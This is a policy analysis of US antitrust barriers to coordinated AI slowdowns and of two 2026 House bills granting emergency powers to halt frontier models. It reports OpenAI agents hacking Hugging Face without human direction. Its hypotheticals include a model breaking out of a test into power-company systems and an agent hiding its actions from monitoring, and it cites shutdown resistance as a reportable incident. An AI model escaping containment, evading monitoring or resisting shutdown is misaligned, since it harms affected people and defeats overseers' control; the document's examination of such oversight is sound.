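On November 30, both companies asked for common rules again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for a federal law. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, gives more detail. The law could cap the computing power that companies use to improve their models, or forbid them to train and deploy models above a given capability level until they have matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option. He also proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using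 a much more capable new model to develop the next one, with limited exceptions for safety work.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safeguards improve. They suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so it would be hard to tell whether a rival was complying. Altman and Brockman also did not say who would enforce the limit. Amodei wants Congress to do so because he thinks only a law can bind every company, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Congress had not passed such a law eleven weeks after his first essay.

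### Coordinated pausing, a design from 2023

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed a joint pause three years earlier. Their scheme would start with a failed safety test and leave the industry's general pace alone. Felstead (2025) describes its five steps in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research.
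3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett considered four versions, from voluntary to compulsory. The table gives Felstead's view of the antitrust risk in each.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Antitrust risk |
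|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Small, if each developer really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with other developers | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all developers share | Some, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

Each developer signs a contract with a mutual auditor, promising to pause when a competitor's model fails its audit. A court could find an agreement between the developers even though they have no contract with each other, because each contract makes sense only if the others sign too.

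The scheme needs a good definition of a similar model. A developer whose model has failed must pause anyway, so it benefits when more of its rivals' models count as similar. Developers might also prefer easy tests, because one failure could stop all of them. A compulsory version would remove the antitrust problem but would still need someone other than the developers to choose the tests and define similarity.

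### Why release dates differ from threat data

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, without asking whether a particular agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

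If one developer tells another that a certain prompt gets past its safeguards, each can still decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge. If they agree on a release date, a customer who doesn't want to wait for one company's model can't get the other's sooner. The analysis Mondaq published treats sharing information about vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defensive techniques as safer under competition law. Capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation are closer to matters on which companies are supposed to compete.

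A safety motive may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978, a professional society that had barred engineers from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The justices rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and only Congress can make an exception for an industry in which it is dangerous. AI companies that justified a joint slowdown by the dangers of racing would make a very similar argument.

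Some lawyers think a slowdown could still be legal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He would treat them as ancillary restraints, which are limits that a legitimate joint project needs to work. Courts have also applied the rule of reason where an industry could not offer its product without agreed limits, as in college sports, where teams need common rules to play each other. But AI companies can sell models without agreeing on when to release them.

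John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by asking for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that delayed releases as a side effect. If a company announces that it wants less output, a plaintiff can easily open a complaint by quoting the announcement.

On September 18, four people who subscribe to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also known as SpaceXAI), according to Infobae and Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. To win, they must prove an agreement; similar behaviour is not enough. The public evidence so far is mainly an essay, several endorsements and separate pauses with different dates and causes. Competitors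 can make an illegal agreement in public, but this is weak evidence of one. Four days after the suit, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that were cheaper than their predecessors, which is unusual for a cartel but doesn't disprove an agreement on pace.

### Three sample agreements

Suppose three leading American developers agree to tell one another within two days about any technique that defeats their safeguards. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold this agreement, because the reports help each company protect its customers and leave it free to compete. But a report on an unreleased model might also reveal how capable the model is and when it will go on sale, so the companies should leave out dates, customers and any test results the recipients don't need, and send the reports only to security staff. If the recipients then hold a call and agree to hold back their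 models until every company has a fix, they have made a different and much riskier agreement.

Now suppose they develop a common test of whether a model helps with biological weapons and promise not to release any model that fails it. Designing the test is joint research, which courts treat fairly leniently. The promise restricts output, but each company may release its model as soon as it passes, so they still compete to finish first. The outcome would depend a good deal on who sets the pass mark. If the test cost $20 million to run, the three leaders could easily afford it, while a start-up might have to give up. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model clears it.

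A common test can also discourage companies from doing better. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that AI companies could face similar accusations if they agreed not to adopt safety measures. A common test would be easier to defend if an outside body set it, published the pass mark and let any developer take it, and if each company remained free to test more strictly. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, which Siegler (2026) describes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

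In the third agreement, all three companies have a finished model in March and agree not to release one before June. A court would probably find this illegal per se, even if the companies spent the three months on safety tests, because they could have run those tests without agreeing on a date. The Justice Department could bring criminal charges, and customers could claim three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers showed that the delay had made their service worth $2 a month less, their losses would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million. Each company could be liable for the full amount.

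The $2 would be hard to prove, since nobody knows what customers would have got from a model they couldn't use. But the companies would also have trouble showing they acted only for safety. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would benefit AI companies financially, because each new generation of models costs more to develop. A joint delay would let them postpone that spending without losing customers to each other.

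### What each legal route protects

Companies that want to cooperate have several legal routes, of which only a few could cover a joint delay.

| Route | What it protects | Could it cover a three-month joint delay? | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business-review letter | Reassurance that the Justice Department doesn't plan to sue | Only if the department approved, and others could still sue | Justice Department |
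| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Reassurance for exchanges of technical threat data | No | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Cooperative research statute | Rule of reason for joint research and standards; lower damages for ventures that notify the agencies | No | The same two agencies, and the courts |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence for actions under an agreement that the president has approved | Possibly | A federal official, the attorney general and the FTC's chair |
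| Proposed exemption for AI threats | A defence for sharing threat information in good faith | Probably not | Justice Department and the courts |
| Government order | Whatever the order requires | Yes, if the order is lawful | The issuing agency and the courts |

Companies request a business-review letter by describing their plan to the Justice Department, which can reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable answer doesn't bind the department in future, and states and private plaintiffs can still sue. Felstead suggests that AI companies may not have asked for a letter because a refusal to answer would increase the uncertainty and invite an investigation.

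In the 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed the exchange properly. A report on a jailbreak fits this description fairly well. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. But it covers only cybersecurity, so it would not protect companies that shared findings on how a model helps someone grow a pathogen. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal of the law.

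The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and standards organisations. If a venture notifies the two agencies, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, so damages of $360 million would fall to $120 million. The Act would suit companies that sign a contract to develop a common test. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so the companies in the joint delay example would still owe the full $360 million. Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

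Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president consult companies and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence. Companies that act under an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the agreement's purpose. A federal official chairs the meetings where the companies draw up the agreement, and the attorney general and the FTC's chair monitor how they carry it out. The section has no expiry date, so it would still apply if most of the Act lapsed on December 11.

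The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to coordinate companies that made and distributed medical supplies, so that hospitals would get more of them during the pandemic. Opponents of an AI slowdown could reasonably argue that a law about defence production was not meant for agreements to produce less. The government could reply that the country is safer if its companies don't lose control of their models. But the president would have to approve the agreement, and Trump opposes a slowdown.

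Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced a narrower exemption on July 23, 2026, in the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let companies share information about AI security threats and help each other respond. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* from Schiff's office (2026). They would also have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only for security, as PolicyRisk explains, and the attorney general could ask a judge to stop them. Price-fixing, market allocation and similar violations would remain illegal, which probably rules out a joint delay. Google's head of government affairs said in a statement published by Banks's office (2026) that the bill would also help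 companies collaborate on standards and benchmarks, so Google apparently expects it to cover common tests.

Bloomberg reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, while Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured it earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating additions to the bill at the end of November. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

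A government order gives companies the best protection, but only if it requires the delay, since a company that delays a model because the law requires it has made no illegal agreement. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and held that tacit approval from officials would not have protected them. If White House officials only asked three AI companies to wait until June, and the companies agreed with each other to do so, customers could sue the companies. This is a weakness of the Trump administration's preference for informal requests. A binding order needs a legal basis, but no American statute clearly lets an official order several developers to delay their models together. An American exemption also would not protect companies from competition law in the European Union.

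### Whether companies need an exemption

Current and former antitrust officials from both parties doubt that AI companies need special treatment. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning large companies would use both to keep competitors out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held that post, argued that companies can make safe products without coordinating and that legitimate cooperation on safety is already legal. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry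 Push for Antitrust Waiver* that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also fear an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

Even if safety cooperation is legal, uncertainty about the law may prevent it. An article in Just Security argues that the law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. Employees of leading developers have often said in private that this is a central reason they don't cooperate more. Company lawyers have an incentive to refuse, because they may have to defend an approval in court but will rarely be blamed for a missed warning.

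The evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation comes mostly from statements by companies and their employees, and a company that doesn't want to share its findings can use the law as an excuse. Some cooperation has gone ahead without an exemption. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and in 2026 they held talks with Google DeepMind. But the models they tested in 2025 were already public. Exchanging access to unreleased models would reveal much more about future products, and it could reveal dangers before customers face them. Start-ups that can't afford specialist lawyers may be deterred more than the large companies that complain about the law.

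Regulators could reduce this uncertainty without Congress. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Ferguson said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. In September Woodward said that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. New guidance would probably give companies enough assurance about vulnerability reports and could help with common tests, because courts are already likely to allow both. It wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, though judges might find it persuasive.

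Guidance can't make a joint delay legal if the Sherman Act forbids it. An exemption could, but it would let the companies choose how long to delay even though they might profit from the delay. If the public needs a delay, it would be better for an authority to order one, set its length and explain the reason. An order would also bind companies that refuse to join, which Amodei gives as a reason to prefer regulation.

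### Developers outside the agreement

In the earlier two-developer example, a penalty made both wait. A third developer in another country might face no penalty and could keep working at full speed. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the first two are and how fast the third can advance.

Suppose American companies lead by nine months of development at their full speed. The table shows how that lead changes if they slow down and an outsider doesn't.

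| What the American companies do | Outsider at full speed | Outsider at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for 3 months | Lead falls to 6 months | Lead falls to 6.75 months |
| Work at half speed for 12 months | Lead falls to 3 months | Lead falls to 6 months |
| Work at half speed indefinitely | Lead disappears after 18 months | Lead disappears after 36 months |

The time until the lead disappears is the lead divided by the difference between the two speeds. If the American companies work at half speed for a year while an outsider continues at full speed, they make six months' progress and are still ahead. Safety researchers gain six months before models reach the level that they would otherwise have had. After 18 months, researchers have gained nine months, but the companies have lost their nine-month lead. If the slowdown continues, the outsider will have the most capable models,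 and it has made no promises.

Restrictions on chips can slow an outsider. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of its H200 chips to China. In November, Commerce also acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips abroad. A government that wants its companies to slow down has good reason to enforce such rules, since every chip that reaches a foreign rival shortens the time available for a slowdown. An outsider that trains its models on the outputs of American models also slows down when American companies release nothing new.

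An agreement with China would remove much of the problem, but China's first reaction was hostile. Alberto reports that President Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and China has little apparent reason to accept an arrangement that would keep it permanently behind.

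How much an outsider matters also depends on the risk. If the main risk is that a company loses control of its own most advanced model, a pause reduces that risk while it lasts, even if a rival is catching up. If the risk is that criminals use a model to attack computers, a pause helps only while they can't get a similar model elsewhere. Whether a similar model was available elsewhere was also the central question in the dispute over Fable 5.

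Open-weight models make this problem permanent because no later agreement can recall the copies. Delaying closed models is therefore most useful before an open model reaches the same level, but the delay only postpones the same attacks unless people use the time to fix weaknesses. Three months could be valuable if companies let the maintainers of hospital and banking software use the new model to fix weaknesses in their code.

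Sacks argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposals but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei says that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves it to a regulator to decide where that begins. A high threshold would spare smaller American companies the cost of compliance and let them catch up while the leaders wait. Under a law based on capability, they would have to follow the same rules once they reached the threshold, so they could catch up with the leaders but not lawfully race past them. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead agreed voluntarily to slow down and Meta did not, Meta could overtake them without breaking any promise.

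## Two bills in Congress for emergency orders against AI developers

The Commerce Department used export controls to stop two Anthropic models in June 2026 because no American statute clearly lets an official halt a dangerous AI model. On July 23, House members introduced two bills that would create that power. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the power to the secretary of commerce and add new reporting and auditing duties. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give it to the secretary of homeland security. Congress has passed neither bill, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act.

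### Three tiers of developers

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by the computation they use in training, their revenue and their spending. Revenue and spending cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. The table draws on the original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
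| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; summarise risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire an independent verification organisation |

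A start-up that spends $3 billion on AI over three years and earns $60 million would be too small to be fined under the California, New York and Illinois laws, but the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer. Even a developer in the lowest tier could owe up to $1 million for each day it failed to report an incident.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability, so a dangerous model might one day be trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Congress would then have to change the law to cover it.

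Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they had good reason to believe one had occurred, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, which would close the main gap in the state laws, but the bill doesn't define loss of control. Unless Commerce asked for more, a report would need only the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Anyone could report an incident confidentially, but the bill doesn't protect employees from being fired for doing so.

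### Independent verification organisations

The annual auditor would check whether a developer follows its own framework. An independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses, would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The developer would have to give the organisation unredacted documents and access to staff and systems, including those for models used only inside the company.

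To pass, a model must have expected benefits that outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $40 billion in benefits, with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, would pass because its expected damage is $10 billion. If the chance were 5 percent, the expected damage would be $50 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1 percent from 5 percent, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement.

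The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the response is adequate. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to make the recommended fixes, although Commerce's regulations might require some of them. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed this model of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

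Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. People harmed by the model could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, so the main deterrent to leniency would have to be the threat of losing the licence.

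### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might still expect evidence that harm is near, because "imminent" ordinarily means that.

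A developer could also argue, as Anthropic did in June, that other models already provide the same help. Under the bill, help with making a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". But the bill separately excludes public information only if people can find it somewhere other than a foundation model. A court would have to decide whether help from a rival's chatbot counts as publicly available.

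The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination of risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent to wait. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons, and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

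The secretary can limit an order's scope and could, for example, let hospitals keep using a model to protect their networks but block the general public, or allow tests only on computers with no internet connection. The secretary must state in each order the conditions for ending it, and must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the secretary decides otherwise.

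### One order from first report to court

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force in 2028, and a very large developer's unreleased model breaks out of a test and reaches the control systems of several electricity companies.

| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| May 1 | Engineers discover the breakout |
| May 4 | The developer's incident report is due |
| May 5 | The verification organisation concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
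| May 8 | Its referral to the secretary is due |
| May 9 | The secretary serves a provisional order, without notice, stopping all use of the model |
| May 12 | Congress must have a copy of the order |
| May 19 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing, which it does |
| June 18 | The decision on the hearing is due |
| June 20 | The secretary issues a final order |
| June 21 | The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington |
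| July 1 | The court must have set a schedule |
| September 18 | The final order ends unless the secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the developer would see the information the secretary had relied on, and the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But the secretary would make the final decision and could choose the hearing officer. The court would decide only whether the final order was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

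In this example, the developer waits 42 days before it can ask a court whether the order is justified. If the developer requested a hearing on May 9, the decision would come sooner, by June 8 at the latest. But if the secretary let the provisional order end without issuing a final one, no court could review it, except on a claim that section 8 or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The 18-day ban on Anthropic's models would have fitted within the 42 days. The secretary could not repeat a provisional order on the same facts, so the bill limits the length of an unreviewed suspension but does not prevent one.

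Disobeying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, or $900 million over the 90 days of a final order. A model that earned $30 million a day would bring in $2.7 billion over the same period, so the fine alone might not be enough to deter its developer. Wilful violations also carry up to ten years in prison.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to stop officials from using other laws to do so, as Commerce did in June. But an official could cite a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign army will use the model. If the developer then sued, a court would have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the official's real reason.

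### The AI Kill Switch Act

The shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), focuses on whether companies can turn off their systems. It would apply to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers it to others, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model could also qualify. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, so it could adapt them more easily than Commerce could adapt the FRONTIER Act's thresholds.

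Each company would have to be able to stop its system, cut off individual users and shut everything down. The department would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. These could be important if a hospital or power company depended on the system.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Covered incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended behaviour also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

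Suppose a company discovers on May 1, 2028, that its widely used AI agent has been hiding its actions from the monitoring software. The company must report this by May 16. After consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security orders the company on May 18 to suspend the agent. The company must comply, preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials then verify that it has, inspecting its offices if necessary.

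The company has 48 hours, until May 20, to ask the secretary to reconsider. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must answer by May 25, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington by July 17. The order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders. If the company defied the order for ten days, it could owe $200 million.

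The bill sets no end date for an order and doesn't require the secretary of homeland security to say what would end it. It also allows an order only after an incident has occurred. If tests showed that a model could teach a novice to make a pathogen, the secretary of commerce could act under the FRONTIER Act before anyone tried to make one. Homeland Security would probably have to wait until the model had misbehaved or people had died.

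| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive an order | Any frontier developer | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from covered AI systems |
| Who issues it | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security |
| What justifies it | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| What it can restrict | Development, deployment and internal use | Operation and access, up to a complete shutdown |
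| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit stated |
| First review by officials | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Petition, with a decision within five days |
| When a court can review it | Generally only after a final order | Immediately, if the company files within 60 days |
| Highest penalty for disobeying | $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day |
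| Power to investigate | Access to verifiers' reports and supporting material | Subpoenas, audits and inspections |

### The Hugging Face incident under both bills

The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July acted without human direction. Most were copies of an unreleased model that was being tested. Both bills appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the hack. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that incidents like this shouldn't be kept secret.

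The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly have required a report, because it covers internal use and its clause on loss of control has no exception for tests. The 72-hour deadline would have started when OpenAI had good reason to believe its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI did, so however short the deadline, Commerce might have learned about the attack from the news and about OpenAI's role only later. A verification organisation might have noticed it earlier, but the bill doesn't require one to watch individual tests.

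It is less certain that the secretary could have issued an order, because the known damage was far below $1 billion. The secretary would have had to show that further tests or use of the same model created a material risk of a much larger cyberattack. The agents' behaviour would have been good evidence of what they could do, but not necessarily that they could cause damage on that scale. If the evidence had supported the finding, the secretary could have banned further hacking tests until OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet. Such an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face but could have reduced the risk from the next test.

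*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, later asked for language on containment. A rule on isolating dangerous models before testing them could have prevented the attack, and officials could enforce it without having to predict a catastrophe.

The AI Kill Switch Act is a poor fit for the incident. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to the incident, but the bill's text is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed what had happened. The bill also excludes anything that occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the agents' activity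 was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

A second problem is that a covered company must offer the technology to others and earn $500 million from it, and a company does neither with an unreleased model. OpenAI's public products would bring it under the law if "such technology" means all of a company's large AI systems, but not if it means the particular model that escaped.

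If the bill had applied, OpenAI's report might have reached Homeland Security more than two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. The department could then have ordered OpenAI to shut the model down, demanded documents and inspected its offices. The powers to demand documents and inspect offices would have been more useful than anything in section 8. The bill's sponsors could cover such a case by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment and adding unreleased models to the definition.

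### Trahan's revisions and the dispute over state laws

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state law by stopping states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this preemption, but a state could argue that duties it already imposes aren't "new".

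Preemption would also start before the federal system was ready. States would lose their powers as soon as the bill became law, but Commerce would have 180 days to create a channel for incident reports, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. For up to six months, developers might not have to report incidents to any state or to the federal government. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to keep the state laws until their replacements are ready. The July text also doesn't make preemption depend on the federal duties surviving in court. If judges struck down the published risk reports as compelled speech, states might still be unable to require anything in their place.

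On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would make the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so state laws that protect people better would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not yet released the full text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

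Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is more protective than a federal floor. For example, a state law that required incident reports within 24 hours, but only if someone had been hurt, would have a stricter deadline than the federal 72 hours but a weaker definition of an incident. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by stating whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties.

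Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard. At a debate on December 1, he warned that inconsistent state rules are particularly expensive for small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption. The argument about small companies applies less to this bill than to AI regulation in general, because few small companies train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The three state laws the bill targets are also very similar, although the next state to pass a law may choose different rules.

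Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied at the same debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes broad preemption. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state rules on developing AI for three years unless Congress renewed the ban. Fiefia considers even three years too long, and the FRONTIER Act's ban has no end date.

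The narrower July version won over some critics. The advocacy group Public Knowledge now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had campaigned against preemption in the earlier draft, ArcaMax reported. ARI called the July bill an improvement but said it still needed critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

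### Prospects after the midterm elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote on a combined AI bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. This helps Trahan's version in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would be 31 votes short of the 290 needed to override him in a full House and 11 short of the 67 needed in the Senate.

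A veto is quite possible if the bill lets stricter state laws stand. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in February it told Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's own AI safety bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Restoring broad preemption might win Republican votes but lose Democratic ones.

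The emergency power itself is less partisan. Both bills have sponsors from both parties, and Moran helps lead a new House AI safety caucus of more than two dozen members. Leadership Now Project, which represents business leaders, has asked for the government to have the power to halt catastrophically risky models. Congress could therefore pass an emergency power without settling the dispute over state laws, perhaps starting from the AI Kill Switch Act.

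### Whether an order is a prior restraint

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens, and American courts rarely allow one. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security. A developer could argue that a model's answers, weights and code are all speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code was a prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

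The government could answer that disconnecting an agent that is breaking into a power company stops conduct and doesn't suppress an opinion. This argument is convincing for hacking agents and most internal use, but less so if an order bars a chatbot from answering questions about viruses or a company from publishing a model's weights. Even then, courts might make an exception for an extreme danger. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

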